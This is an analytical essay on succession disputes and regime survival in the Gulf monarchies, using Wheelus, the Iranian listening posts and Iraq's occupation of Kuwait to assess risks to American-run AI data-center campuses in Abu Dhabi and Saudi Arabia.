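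The first problem at the campus would be that an officer at the gate could receive contradictory orders from people who each had a plausible right to give them. Who protects the site does not appear to be public, but a plausible arrangement is contract guards at the gate, Abu Dhabi police outside it, and the armed forces in reserve. The contract guards would answer to G42 or its subsidiary Khazna, and so to Tahnoon. The police would answer to the emirate's government, whose executive council Khaled chairs. The armed forces would answer to the federal president, and that post would be vacant. A vice president can stand in, but there are now two, Mansour and the ruler of Dubai, and it isn't obvious which would command the armed forces.

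The next problem would be who had the authority to sign for G42. Peng Xiao could keep signing until its board dismissed him. Khaled might appoint a new board by decree, and Tahnoon might reply that only the shareholders could do that. OpenAI and Oracle would then have conflicting written instructions from G42, their landlord, about whether to admit a new management team.

Staff on the site would have to obey whoever controlled the gate about who could enter and leave. Their employers would have more say over the computers, because engineers abroad could keep existing services running and refuse to create new administrator accounts. The companies would also consult the US government, since they need its permission to export advanced chips. Antena 3 describes Tahnoon as having close personal and financial ties to the Trump White House, so the US government might not be neutral.

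Refusing all changes to the access list could also draw the operators into the quarrel. If Tahnoon's people already had access when the president died, a freeze would let them keep it, and Khaled could reasonably see that as taking sides. The operators could reduce this risk by agreeing with G42 in advance which office, rather than which person, may change the list.

### A contested transfer in Riyadh

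King Salman's death would probably be the easier case. When King Abdullah died in 2015, Salman was already chairing cabinet meetings as crown prince, according to Brookings' *Succession in Saudi Arabia*, and he took over at once. Mohammed bin Salman already holds far more power than Salman did as crown prince.

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's death while his father was still alive would be harder to manage. King Salman could name another of his own sons as heir, because the ban on a king and crown prince from the same branch of the family does not apply while a son of the founder is king. Candidates would include Khalid and Abdulaziz, the energy minister, whom the king also put in charge of government procurement in August 2026. But Steinberg cites many reports that the king has had at least one stroke and has dementia. Princes from other branches could claim that someone else had made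 the choice and ask the Allegiance Council to reject it.

Command of the troops would then depend on several men who had all answered to the crown prince. Khalid would start with the army. The Interior Ministry, the National Guard and the State Security agency have their own chiefs, who might wait to see who was winning. The king made his November appointment by royal order, on a proposal from the defense minister. If Khalid also controlled the royal court, he could use the same procedure to replace commanders who hesitated. An Interior Ministry force guards the kingdom's oil facilities, and if it also guarded Humain's data centers, the interior minister would decide who got in.

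Mohammed bin Salman chairs both Humain and the Public Investment Fund, so his death would leave both without a chairman and Humain with no one who had undisputed authority to sign for it. The fund's governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan, might sign for a while, but he owes his position to Mohammed bin Salman, and a new heir could dismiss him.

Humain's engineers would probably obey whoever controlled access to its sites and paid their salaries. American companies would have less to lose than in Abu Dhabi, because Humain is meant to operate its own sites. They could stop sending chips, spare parts and software updates, but a prince who took control of Humain could keep using the installed chips until too many of them failed.

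## Why the Gulf monarchies have survived

A disputed succession would change the ruler of Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia but leave the monarchy in place. A revolution or an army coup could bring in people with no interest in keeping the royal family's foreign partners. Neither has brought down any of the six Gulf monarchies since independence, but *Resilient Royals* (Yom and Gause 2012) lists six other Arab monarchies that fell between 1952 and 1969, including those of Egypt, Iraq and Libya. Iran's monarchy fell in 1979. Political scientists have three main explanations for the difference: oil money, the ruling families themselves, and the families' allies at home and abroad.

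### Oil money

A rentier state gets its income mainly from abroad, such as from oil sales, rather than from taxing its people. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in 1970 from the case of Iran under the shah, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani applied it to the Arab world in *The Rentier State* (1987). In their account, foreign buyers pay the government directly, so few citizens help earn the money. The government spends it on public jobs, subsidies and free services. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the state is run, and anyone who wants a larger share of the money does better by courting officials than by organizing against them. Oil revenue also pays for police and soldiers to use against those who still object.

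Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that exported more oil relative to the size of their economies tended to be more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He found at least limited support for each of the three explanations he tested: low taxes and patronage, spending on security forces, and the failure of oil-based growth to bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. Latin America seems to be an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to democratize if they had oil.

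Ross's test also measured how democratic a state was, not whether its rulers kept power. When officers overthrew Libya's king in 1969, one oil-funded autocracy replaced another. Libya therefore fits Ross's finding, even though its monarchy fell.

### The ruling family

Herb, in *All in the Family* (1999), criticized rentier theory and argued that the monarchies survived mainly because of their ruling families. In a dynastic monarchy, the ruling family as a group holds the main ministries and military commands and decides who rules. Officers outside the family find it hard to organize a coup when princes run the army and the police. The princes would lose their posts and incomes if the monarchy fell, so they have reason to settle their quarrels before outsiders can exploit them. When two princes compete, the rest tend to back the likely winner, who will hand out the jobs. This would explain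 why families could depose a ruler, as in Qatar in 1995, without losing the throne.

Michael Herb's *All in the Family* compares eight monarchies that survived with five that fell, according to a 2001 review of the book. One of the five was Afghanistan, whose 1964 constitution barred the king's relatives from politics. Nine years later his cousin Mohammed Daoud, a former prime minister, seized power with the help of army officers and abolished the monarchy. A dynastic monarchy would probably have kept Daoud in a senior post.

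Jordan and Morocco are harder for Herb to explain, because their kings have survived without giving relatives the main ministries. The Gulf families, his best examples, also have oil and foreign protection, so the effect of family rule is hard to isolate. Appointing relatives doesn't work everywhere, either. Barany notes in *Revolt and Resilience in the Arab Kingdoms* that the practice caused widespread revulsion in the republics of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya.

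### Allies at home and abroad

Yom and Gause attributed the monarchies' survival to a coalition of different social groups, income from oil or aid, and a foreign patron. They doubted that monarchy itself protects a regime.

Kuwait's ruling family nearly lost power in a legislative revolt in 1938, then built a coalition by giving Sunni merchants, the Shia minority and the tribes a political voice. Oil money helps keep such allies loyal. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Kuwait gave every citizen $3,500 and a year of free basic food, and Saudi Arabia committed $130 billion to jobs, pay rises and development. If money isn't enough, a foreign patron can excuse repression or send troops.

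Yom and Gause argue that rulers built broad coalitions when they faced serious resistance early on and were too weak to crush it. The kings of Egypt, Iraq and Libya either faced no such struggle or thought foreign support would be enough, so they had few defenders when their officers turned on them. Bahrain's Al Khalifa family did not have to bargain either, because Britain put down the unrest there in the 1950s.

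Each of the eight Arab monarchies that survived 2011 had at least two of the three supports, and Yom and Gause considered that enough to explain its survival.

### Testing the explanations on six cases

| Case | Oil income | Royal relatives in key posts | Coalition at home | Foreign patron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1952 | Little | Few | Narrow | Britain, which did not intervene | Army officers took power |
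| Iraq, 1958 | Substantial | Few, though the king's uncle had great influence | Narrow | Britain, which did not save the king | Army officers took power |
| Libya, 1969 | High | Few | Narrow | Britain and the United States, which did not intervene | Army officers took power |
| Iran, 1979 | High | Few | Lost by 1978 | United States, which did not save the shah | Revolution |
| Kuwait, 1990–91 | High | Many | Broad | United States | Iraq drove the family out; a US-led coalition restored it |
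| Bahrain, 2011 | Moderate | Many | Mainly the Sunni minority | Saudi Arabia | The monarchy survived |

Oil income alone explains their survival poorly, since the monarchies in Iraq, Libya and Iran fell despite having plenty of it. Defenders of the rentier explanation can say that those rulers spent the money poorly, and Yom and Gause think today's Gulf rulers learned from Iran to distribute it widely. That is plausible, but it means survival depends on political choices as well as oil.

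The same three countries are a problem for Yom and Gause's two-out-of-three rule, because their monarchies fell even though each had oil and a Western patron. Perhaps a patron counts only if it is willing to act, but then nobody can tell whether a ruler has such a patron until a crisis comes. The coalition test is also somewhat flexible. Yom and Gause say Qatar has no broad coalition but doesn't need one, because its citizen population is small and homogeneous.

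Herb's explanation fits the pattern best, though he developed it partly from these cases, knowing how they had ended. It is most convincing about army coups, but mass strikes and demonstrations brought down the shah of Iran, and it isn't obvious how having more princes in the cabinet would have helped against them. A stronger family might have replaced the sick and hesitant shah in time, but that is speculation.

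Kuwait shows the limits of all three supports. Its oil made it worth invading, and neither princes in the ministries nor friendship with Washington prevented Iraq's invasion. The supports helped the ruling family more after the invasion. Most of the family escaped and controlled large investments abroad, and in October 1990 Kuwaiti opposition figures agreed to back its return in exchange for a promise to restore the constitution. But without a foreign army to expel the Iraqis, the family might have remained a wealthy and united government in exile.

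### Bahrain in 2011

Of the Gulf monarchies, Bahrain's came closest to falling during the Arab uprisings. At the height of the protests in February 2011, well over 100,000 people marched in a country with fewer than 570,000 citizens. Most wanted constitutional reform, and some Sunnis joined the Shia majority. Calls to overthrow the monarchy grew as repression increased.

Family rule both helped and hurt the king. One of the opposition's main demands was a new cabinet, but Yom and Gause report that powerful relatives, including the prime minister and the military chief, rejected such concessions. Their refusal convinced some protesters that the monarchy itself had to go. Herb's theory can explain why the family and its security forces stayed united, but it explains less about how that unity made compromise harder.

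Bahrain's spending also complicates the rentier explanation. By 2021 the defense and interior ministries and the National Guard accounted for 55.4% of public wages, and almost all security jobs went to Sunnis, according to an analysis published by the London School of Economics (LSE 2023). The government was using public wages more to secure a loyal force from the Sunni minority than to win the consent of the majority.

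In March 2011, Saudi Arabia led about 1,500 soldiers and police from the Gulf states into Bahrain. The wealthier monarchies also pledged $20 billion to help stabilize Bahrain and Oman. According to Yom and Gause, the outside troops discouraged new protests and freed Bahrain's own forces to arrest opposition leaders. The monarchy might have survived without them, since its own forces had not mutinied. The outside force was small and may have mattered mostly as a sign that Saudi Arabia would send more if necessary.

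### Davidson's failed prediction

In *After the Sheikhs* (2012), the political scientist Christopher Davidson predicted that most of the Gulf monarchies, at least in their existing form, would be gone within two to five years. He expected buying support to become unaffordable while unemployment, repression and social media emboldened the opposition. All six ruling families were still in power five years later.

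Davidson's prediction failed partly because oil stayed at around $100 a barrel until 2014, so the money lasted longer than he expected. When the price then fell by more than half, governments drew on savings, borrowed and cut subsidies. This was a fair test of his argument, and no revolution followed. In Bahrain, the opposition was by then too weak to take much advantage of the cuts. The Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington described how five years of unrest and polarization had damaged the country's political societies, which stand in for banned parties. Davidson also underestimated how far rich monarchies would go to keep a poorer one solvent. In 2018, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait gave Bahrain a $10 billion interest-free loan.

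Davidson's claim is partly defensible because it includes the phrase "in their existing form," and power in Saudi Arabia did shift from a broad group of princes to one man. But few people would call that a collapse. Gause observed in *Kings for All Seasons* that people had been writing these monarchies off as anachronisms for decades. Temple University's *The survival of the Arab monarchies* (2012) quotes a more careful claim from Yom, who thought the monarchies' downfall would be "no longer as far-fetched" if they lost their oil wealth, favorable geography and outside backing.

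### What the war has done to these supports

The war that began in February 2026 has strained all three of Yom's conditions. Oil and gas output from the Gulf exporters directly affected by the war fell from 33 million barrels a day in February to about 19 million in May, according to The National's *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026* (2026). By September, crude shipments had recovered to more than 75% of their prewar level.

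The rentier explanation depends more on a state's savings than on its income in a single year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected Kuwait's economy to shrink by 16.7% in 2026 and Qatar's by 15.6% (EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters*, 2026). But the Gulf states entered the war with a combined sovereign wealth of more than $3 trillion (Khaleej Times' *GCC stays steady as IMF, World Bank flag slowdown risks*, 2026). The insurer Allianz estimates that they could run combined deficits of $475 billion from 2026 to 2030, about a sixth of that sum (Hindustan Times' *The Gulf survived a short, hot war*). The richest states could probably keep paying their supporters for years. The UAE is in an especially good position because its pipelines bypass the Strait of Hormuz, and the IMF now expects its economy to grow slightly in 2026.

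The coalition behind Kuwait's ruling family may be under more strain than the country's finances. The emir suspended parliament in 2024. The economist Justin Alexander argues in The National's *How Gulf economies fight back from effects of the Iran war* (2026) that this should make it easier to issue debt and pass delayed reforms. On Yom and Gause's reasoning, the suspension also takes a political voice from the merchants, tribes and Shia whose support the family once won by giving them one.

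The war does not obviously affect the dynastic explanation, since the princes would still lose their positions if a monarchy fell. But Saudi Arabia had already moved away from family rule before the war, and princes who lost their posts in 2017 have less reason to defend the present arrangement.

War can strengthen a ruler. Justin Gengler argued in a 2016 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, based on surveys from four Gulf states, that rulers can win support more cheaply by stressing threats and their own ability to provide security than by handing out benefits. This approach works less well if missiles keep getting through the country's defenses.

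The war has raised more doubt about foreign protection than about any other reason for the monarchies' survival. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has repeatedly asked President Trump to bomb the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia firing missiles at Saudi cities, and Trump has refused. American forces have also failed to stop many attacks on their own base in Bahrain, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarized in Báo Mới's *Bahrain đang phải trả giá đắt*. But intercepting missiles is different from helping a king against his own people, as Saudi Arabia did in Bahrain in 2011. The war has not tested whether Saudi Arabia would do so again.

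### Bahrain's finances in 2026

Bahrain's survival is the hardest to explain because it has the weakest coalition, has the least money and most needs a patron. In April the IMF expected its economy to shrink by 0.5% in 2026, according to The National's *Iran war puts Bahrain's flimsy fiscal buffers in spotlight* (2026). By October the IMF forecast was a fall of 11.3%. Oil and gas normally provide about half of government revenue, and almost all of Bahrain's crude exports pass through the strait.

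AGSI's *Bahrain's Familiar Economic Predicament* (November 30) cites the IMF's estimate that Bahrain's government debt is 162.8% of GDP. The credit-rating agency S&P expects a deficit of 12.3% of GDP. Bahrain's central bank held about $5.17 billion in foreign currency in March but $2.36 billion in September, according to Khaberni's *البحرين فقدت نصف احتياطاتها منذ بدء حرب ايران* (2026). That is less than the $2.7 billion in foreign-currency debt that Bahrain must repay in 2027.

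It can still borrow, but only at high interest rates. In June, investors placed more than $3.2 billion in orders for a $1 billion bond paying 7.125%. By October, the yield on the country's bonds due in 2028 had reached about 9%. Without a new rescue, it might have to devalue its currency and default, in the *Journal*'s assessment.

A rescue of Bahrain looks likely. The UAE agreed to a $5.4 billion currency swap in April, which lets Bahrain's central bank draw on Emirati funds. Five people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in October that the UAE would lead a further package, though its size and date were not settled. The neighbors have less to spare than in 2018, but another $10 billion would be only about a third of 1% of the Gulf's sovereign wealth. Saudi Arabia also has a strong interest in preventing an uprising in Bahrain, because it has its own Shia communities across the causeway.

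AGSI expects new aid to come with stricter conditions. Wages, subsidies and transfers make up around 60% of government spending, so serious cuts would reduce citizens' incomes. Cuts to security jobs would anger the Sunnis on whom the monarchy depends, while cuts to subsidies would hurt a Shia majority that already has less access to those jobs. Aid could therefore prevent a default and still set off protests at a time when Saudi forces are busy with the Houthis, though they could probably still send another 1,500 men.

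## Foreign bases and listening posts lost to revolution: Libya 1969 and Iran 1979

The United States lost important installations when revolutions overthrew the monarchies of Libya in 1969 and Iran in 1979. Libya's new rulers told the Americans to leave Wheelus Air Base, near Tripoli, and the Air Force packed up and left over several months. In Iran, the government whose forces guarded two secret listening posts collapsed within weeks. The CIA evacuated one post, and Iranians held the American technicians captive at the other. An operator could lose an AI campus in either way, but it could save much more if it were evicted in an orderly way than if the forces guarding the campus collapsed.

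### A base that depended on one king

Harold Josif, then the embassy's second-ranking diplomat, recalled in an interview published by ADST (2016) that Wheelus was the largest American air base in the world by area. Five or six thousand people lived there. Pilots stationed in Europe came to practice bombing because Libya's weather was much better for flying. Either government could give a year's notice to end the base agreement starting on December 24, 1970, so the Americans had a right to stay until late 1971.

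King Idris wanted the Americans to stay. David Newsom, a former ambassador to Libya who was now assistant secretary of state for African affairs, told a White House crisis meeting in November 1969 that the United States had kept the base largely because the king hoped it would protect him and his family. His remarks are recorded in the State Department's *Minutes of the Washington Special Actions Group Meeting*. The demand for withdrawal had come up twice under the monarchy, and officials had long assumed that it would return once the king was gone. The Air Force had already cut maintenance spending and begun looking for other sites, according to Walter Boyne's *The Years of Wheelus* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008).

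On September 1, 1969, young army officers led by Muammar Qaddafi overthrew Idris while he was abroad. The coup surprised the American embassy. The officers left Wheelus alone and promised to protect foreign interests. They also had a practical reason for caution, because Libya's air force operated from Wheelus and depended entirely on American supplies, as *Memorandum From Harold Saunders of the National Security Council Staff* noted on the day of the coup.

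CIA analysts suspected that the new regime's moderation was partly meant to prevent Western intervention. The CIA's *Implications of the Libyan Coup*, dated September 16, 1969, gave the base a 50-50 chance of surviving until late 1971 and almost no chance of surviving longer.

### Why Washington did not resist

On October 30, eight weeks after the coup, Libya's foreign minister handed Ambassador Joseph Palmer a formal note asking for talks on the "urgent evacuation" of the base, according to the State Department's *Telegram 1134 From the Embassy Office in Benghazi* (1969). The minister understood the termination terms but wanted the Americans to agree to leave sooner. He also complained that the base had been used to smuggle two Libyans out of the country. One of them was probably a Libyan Jew whom the head of the base's schools had hidden in a crate labeled as musical instruments and sent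 to Malta.

By then the Libyans had stopped the training flights. Newsom told the crisis group that they had no right to do this, but that the United States had gone along because objecting seemed likely to make matters worse. Control of the base had in effect already changed, since the Americans still lived there and owned the equipment but the Libyans were deciding how they could use it.

The secretaries of state and defense soon approved a reply offering talks on withdrawal, without first asking President Nixon. Saunders explained in *Instructions on Wheelus Base*, a memo to national security adviser Henry Kissinger, that they had in effect assumed the base was lost. The remaining decision was whether to fight or give way gracefully.

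The United States gave way mainly because of oil. American companies produced 90% of Libya's oil, and replacing what they had built there would have cost about $5 billion. Europe got a quarter of its oil from Libya. About 6,000 Americans lived in the country, most of them connected with the oil industry, and many worked far from Wheelus.

Kissinger's crisis group had asked what pressure the United States could put on Libya, and National Security Council staff reviewed the options in the State Department's *Possible Alternative Pressures on Present Libyan Regime* (1969). The most forceful was sending enough troops to hold the American and British bases. Existing agreements allowed this, at least until 1971. But Britain would probably refuse to take part, other countries might not let the troops fly over, and the troops couldn't protect every American in Libya. The staff also considered breaking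 relations, reducing oil purchases, withdrawing technicians and threatening to freeze Libya's reserves. They recommended none of these, mainly because Libya could retaliate against the oil companies.

At the November 24 meeting, Kissinger said the group seemed to have concluded that the United States could do nothing. The group dropped the idea of a show of force after he questioned whether anyone would believe it. Warren Nutter, a Defense Department official, asked what would happen if the Americans gave up the Wheelus base and Libya then nationalized the oil companies anyway. Libya did roughly that, nationalizing BP's operations in 1971 and taking 51% of the main American producers in 1973. Still, it is hard to see how keeping the base would have protected the companies for longer.

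### The negotiation and the departure

Most of Ambassador Palmer's instructions were about how to leave, according to a draft cable forwarded by Saunders in *Negotiating Instructions on Wheelus Base*. Palmer was to insist that the base agreement remain in force until the last Americans had gone. He was also to try to regain effective control of both gates, which suggests that the Libyans had at least partly taken them over. If the Libyans asked for equipment, he was to say that American law required a survey before the United States could dispose of any. Unless Libya allowed time for the survey, the Americans would take everything that was not a permanent structure.

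The instructions also ruled out an arrangement Libya had suggested to the British, in which the troops would leave immediately and the Libyans would handle the civilians and equipment afterward. That would have left the Americans with no troops on the site to protect their civilians or equipment.

The talks opened in mid-December, and within about a week the two sides had agreed on a withdrawal deadline of June 30, 1970. The United States had wanted until September. Newsom noted in *Conclusion of Agreement Regarding Wheelus* that Britain's decision to leave its own bases by March 31 had made it harder to insist on a later date. But Libya accepted that the base agreement would apply until the last airman and aircraft had gone.

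The talks could have failed if Washington had helped Qaddafi's opponents, because he would then have had much less reason to allow an orderly departure. In early December, Libya's defense minister asked for American help against his rivals in the government. Palmer advised refusing so that the United States could work with whoever won. The defense and interior ministers then took part in a failed attempt to overthrow Qaddafi, who hinted that Washington and London had helped them. An American official had met one of the plotters, and Palmer drafted a statement in case the meetings became public, according to the document summaries in the State Department's *Libya*.

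The Libyans kept pressing for vehicles, equipment and removable buildings in return for their cooperation. There was also at least one confrontation, though the story has probably been exaggerated in retelling. According to *Why Air Force Legend 'Chappie' James Almost Shot Moammar Gadhafi*, Qaddafi drove a column of half-tracks at full speed through the base's housing area. Colonel Daniel James, the American commander, closed the gate and walked out to meet him. James recalled that both men were armed and that he told Qaddafi to take his hand off his pistol.

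The last 48 airmen left for Germany on June 11, 1970, a little over nine months after the coup. The State Department's *Wheelus Air Force Base Closure* lists what became of the property. The Air Force removed equipment worth $21 million and sold Libya about $900,000 of less important equipment and $750,000 of aircraft fuel. Buildings and other permanent structures, worth $43 million after depreciation, passed to Libya without compensation, as the agreement had always provided. The Americans left behind about twice the value they removed, most of it in structures they could not have moved.

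The Air Force could also do the work elsewhere, and it transferred the weapons training to other bases, mostly in Spain and Turkey. Libya said repeatedly that it would not let foreigners control Wheelus, but Soviet troops later moved in at Libya's invitation, according to Boyne.

### The listening posts at Behshahr and Kabkan

The CIA's two posts in northern Iran, Behshahr and Kabkan, were much smaller. They picked up the radio signals that Soviet missiles sent back during tests, which helped the United States check whether the Soviet Union was complying with arms-control agreements. Behshahr was near the Caspian coast. Kabkan was on a 6,500-foot mountain in the northeast, about 650 miles from the Soviet launch site at Tyuratam.

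The Federation of American Scientists' *A Sourcebook on the TACKSMAN I and TACKSMAN II ELINT Bases* (2024) reprints several accounts of the two posts. Philip McCabe, who had worked at both, told the *New York Times* in 1979 that 15 to 18 Americans usually ran Kabkan, while a few more rested at a camp in the valley. Iranians served as guards, technicians, clerks and cooks. A plane from Tehran brought supplies twice a week.

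The posts depended on one ruler even more than Wheelus had. At his trial after the revolution, the Iranian general Hashem Berenjian said that the shah had given the CIA his private garden at Behshahr. The air force supplied workers and protection, but Berenjian described himself as a go-between with no direct relationship with the Americans. He had an obvious motive to play down his role. Even so, few Iranian officers probably knew what the Americans were doing or felt responsible for keeping them there.

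The shah left Iran on January 16, 1979, and the CIA's technicians abandoned Behshahr on January 31. On February 11 the army declared itself neutral and the shah's last government fell. After that, no one in Tehran could be sure that guards at a remote post would follow orders.

The Americans at Kabkan had stayed on, perhaps because the site was so valuable. In February, Iranian guards and employees seized the site and refused to let them leave. Later accounts generally say that the Iranians wanted their back pay and that the American embassy paid to get the technicians out. In May, William Branigin of the *Washington Post* called the captors revolutionaries. Both descriptions may be right, since an unpaid guard could also support the revolution. All 22 technicians had left Iran by the beginning of March.

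The embassy could hardly have sent a rescue force. Militants had held its staff for several hours on February 14, and American forces in Iran then shrank from about 10,000 people to about a dozen, according to *Held Hostage in Iran*. After other militants seized the embassy again that November, the CIA concluded that there was "little effective defense" in such conditions against an organized and determined group (*Iran*, 1981). Kabkan's captors were already inside the site, so they needed even less organization.

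### What remained in Iran, and how the United States replaced it

Iranian guards protected the Behshahr site after the Americans left. When Branigin visited in May 1979, about 50 airmen were looking after it under a 23-year-old lieutenant with orders to keep everything as the Americans had left it until the two governments decided what to do. The airmen kept the generators full and the air conditioning on. Only the lieutenant knew the combination to the operations building. He let the local revolutionary militia staff a checkpoint on the access road but did not trust them inside.

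The equipment was still humming, but it probably wasn't collecting anything useful, since a source told Branigin that it needed technicians. The source also said that the secret coding equipment had been "taken care of." It was less clear whether the Americans had destroyed all their documents. They seem to have left in a hurry, because there were still clothes in their houses and, beside the radar dome, six unused drums for destroying documents. It is even less certain what the Kabkan team destroyed.

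Kabkan was a serious loss because it stood on a high mountain close to the border, where its antennas could pick up a missile's signals early in flight, while the curve of the earth still hid the missile from more distant stations. Defense Secretary Harold Brown estimated that the United States would need about a year to recover enough coverage to verify a new arms treaty. CIA director Stansfield Turner reportedly thought full recovery would take until 1984.

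Satellites and stations in Turkey filled part of the gap left by the loss of the Iranian posts. China also agreed to host two posts in its western region of Xinjiang, at Korla and Qitai, which were working by the early 1980s. The Americans supplied the equipment and trained Chinese technicians to run it, and the two governments shared the results. This left no American staff for local guards to capture, but gave China much more control over the work.

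Iran eventually reused both sites. Satellite images show dish antennas at Behshahr from 2004 onward and construction near Kabkan in 2024. Nobody outside Iran seems to know exactly what the sites are now used for.

### Eviction and collapse compared

| | Wheelus | Behshahr | Kabkan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from trigger to loss | Eight weeks from the coup to the formal demand; nine months to the handover | About two weeks from the shah's departure to the evacuation | Less than three weeks from the fall of the government to the technicians' departure |
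| Who held the gate | Disputed between Libyans and Americans | Iranian airmen | Iranian guards, who joined in holding the Americans |
| What the new rulers wanted | The foreigners out and the airfield for themselves | The site kept intact while they decided | No clear plan for the site |
| What the Americans saved | Their people and most of the important movable equipment | Their people and apparently the coding secrets | Their people; little is known about the rest |

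The speed differed mostly because Libya had a leader who could make and enforce a deal, and Iran did not. Qaddafi was hostile, but he could order his soldiers to let trucks and aircraft leave. In February 1979 the new government in Tehran may have been no more hostile to the technicians than Qaddafi was to the airmen, but it could not guarantee that men on a distant mountain would obey it. A weak new government can therefore be more dangerous to foreign staff than a strong, unfriendly one.

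### How far this applies to an AI campus

Like the Iranian posts, a Gulf campus would have local guards around foreign engineers. If the authority commanding the guards collapsed, the engineers could find themselves unable to leave while they still had access to their machines. Operators could prepare for this fairly cheaply by ensuring that the guards' wages do not depend on a single bank or official, and by deciding in advance when staff should leave.

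A data center's operator would also lose less by leaving early than the CIA did, because engineers abroad could keep an AI cluster running for a time, while Behshahr was useless without technicians on site.

The comparison is weaker on the host's incentives, because a new government would have good reason to keep a campus running. The campus could sell computing to the host's own government and companies, and a local company owns the buildings at Stargate UAE. The listening posts earned Iran no income, and Libya had so much oil money by 1969 that it could easily do without the payments for Wheelus.

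Libya's oil fields may be the better comparison. Qaddafi's government at first respected the oil companies' agreements, except in one case involving a company with close ties to the old king's associates. It took over much of the industry only once it was more secure. A new government in Abu Dhabi might likewise let the American operators stay while it learned how much it needed them. National Security Council staff warned in 1969 that if American oil technicians left, Libya could hire replacements from the Soviet bloc. A country hosting an AI data center might turn to Chinese engineers if it lost its American ones.

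The same commercial value would make an orderly departure harder. Qaddafi wanted the Americans gone, so he had a reason to let them take their equipment. Most of an AI campus's value is usually in its chips and servers, rather than in runways and buildings as at Wheelus. A government that wanted to keep the campus working might let the engineers go home but not let them take the hardware.

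## Capture by an invading army: Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, 1990–91

An invading army may want to keep the engineers as well as the hardware. Iraq could keep both after it invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, because its troops controlled the whole country within four days. Kuwait's government escaped to Saudi Arabia and kept its foreign investments.

### What Iraq controlled

On August 8 Iraq announced that it had annexed Kuwait, and the next day the UN Security Council declared the annexation void. For the next seven months Iraq could do as it liked with anything on Kuwaiti soil, but foreign banks and courts would not treat it as the owner.

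Iraq gained little from the oil fields, refineries and export terminals, because a UN embargo imposed on August 6 cut off nearly all foreign buyers. Kuwaiti oil workers kept some production going for local use while Iraqi troops packed explosives around the wellheads.

The Iraqis emptied the central bank's vaults of gold and banknotes. Kuwait could cancel the stolen notes, and it issued a new series in March 1991, but it had to wait until after the war for Iraq to return more than 3,000 gold bars. The operator of a captured data center could likewise cancel passwords from abroad, but the captor would still have the chips.

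Iraq also cut Kuwait's international telephone links. Iraqi forces seized the equipment and archives of KUNA, the state news agency, and arrested staff, but its London office kept transmitting news, according to the Kuwait Times article *KUNA's robust message continued during Iraqi invasion*.

### Foreign staff as hostages

Iraq began detaining foreigners before it had decided what to do with most of the equipment. On the first day, its troops seized American drilling workers near the border. A British Airways flight landed in Kuwait to refuel that morning, and Iraq detained the more than 360 people on board. The plane stayed at the airport and was destroyed during the war.

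A week later Iraq closed the border to most foreigners. In mid-August it began moving several hundred Westerners and Japanese to refineries, power stations, dams and military sites as human shields. Iraq could use a foreign engineer this way regardless of what he knew about the equipment.

Citizens of friendlier countries were also at some risk. The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main arms supplier, but Iraq kept thousands of Soviet specialists from leaving by insisting that they finish their contracts. It seems to have wanted their skills as well as some influence over Moscow.

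Iraq began releasing women and children at the end of August, released some men to visiting politicians, and freed everyone else in December. It never won a major concession in return. The hostages had left before the bombing started, so nobody knows how well they would have protected the sites. But for four months, the hostages' governments had to consider them when making decisions about Iraq.

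At the Kabkan listening post in 1979, the American embassy reportedly freed its technicians by paying the guards' wages. Foreign employers in Kuwait could not pay for their staff's release, because a government was holding the staff for political reasons. The operator of an AI campus would have to get its engineers out before the border closed, and employers in Kuwait had at most a week to do so.

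### The Kuwait Airways aircraft

Ten Kuwait Airways airliners, eight Airbuses and two Boeing 767s, were at the airport when the Iraqis arrived. The English judge Steel (2005) traced what happened to each in *Kuwait Airways Corp v Iraqi Airways Corp*. On August 6, Iraq's transport minister told the head of Iraqi Airways, the state airline, to fly the planes to Iraq for "safe keeping." Nine had left by August 9, and the tenth followed on August 20, after repairs.

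Iraq had more trouble using the planes than taking them. Iraqi Airways was only starting to set up an Airbus operation, so in mid-August it tried to recruit Kuwait Airways' engineers. It chose the five smaller Airbuses for flights between Baghdad and Kuwait and began repainting them, but it could not start the service without a team of qualified engineers, which it did not have until the end of September. In January 1991 the airline still had only three Iraqi crews for those five planes. Anyone who captured an AI cluster would probably face a similar delay while looking for people who knew the system.

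A decree called Resolution 369, which took effect on September 17, dissolved Kuwait Airways and transferred all its property to Iraqi Airways. Four of the planes were at Mosul when the US-led coalition began its air campaign in January, and the bombing destroyed them or damaged them beyond repair. Iraqi crews flew the other six to Iran, which impounded them and later returned them to Kuwait Airways, according to the Law Gazette.

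Kuwait Airways sued in London in January 1991, while Iraq still occupied Kuwait. It valued the aircraft at $630 million, according to ch-aviation's *Iraqi Airways set to disburse 500mn to Kuwait*. It first had to overcome state immunity, the rule that generally bars a country's courts from judging a foreign state's sovereign acts. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that flying the planes out of Kuwait was part of a sovereign act of seizure. But it held that immunity did not cover what Iraqi Airways did after the decree took effect, because the airline was then treating the planes as its own. The decree had therefore made the airline easier to sue by giving it a claim to own the planes.

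The English courts then refused to recognize the decree, so in English law Kuwait Airways had never lost ownership of the planes. The Court of Appeal gave three reasons in *Kuwait Airways Corporation v Iraqi Airways Company (Nos 4 & 5)*: Iraq had never been the government of Kuwait in law or in fact, the decree reached beyond Iraq's own territory, and recognizing such a clear breach of international law would be against English public policy. The House of Lords upheld the decision in 2002.

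Who should pay for the four planes lost at Mosul was a separate question from who owned them. The courts at first accepted that the Iraqi government would have parked the planes there anyway, and that Iraqi Airways therefore had not caused the loss. Kuwait Airways then showed that Iraqi Airways' former head and another manager had lied in court about how early they began absorbing the fleet, and had relied on forged letters. A former Iraqi Airways official later handed over files that the airline's legal adviser had asked him to hide.

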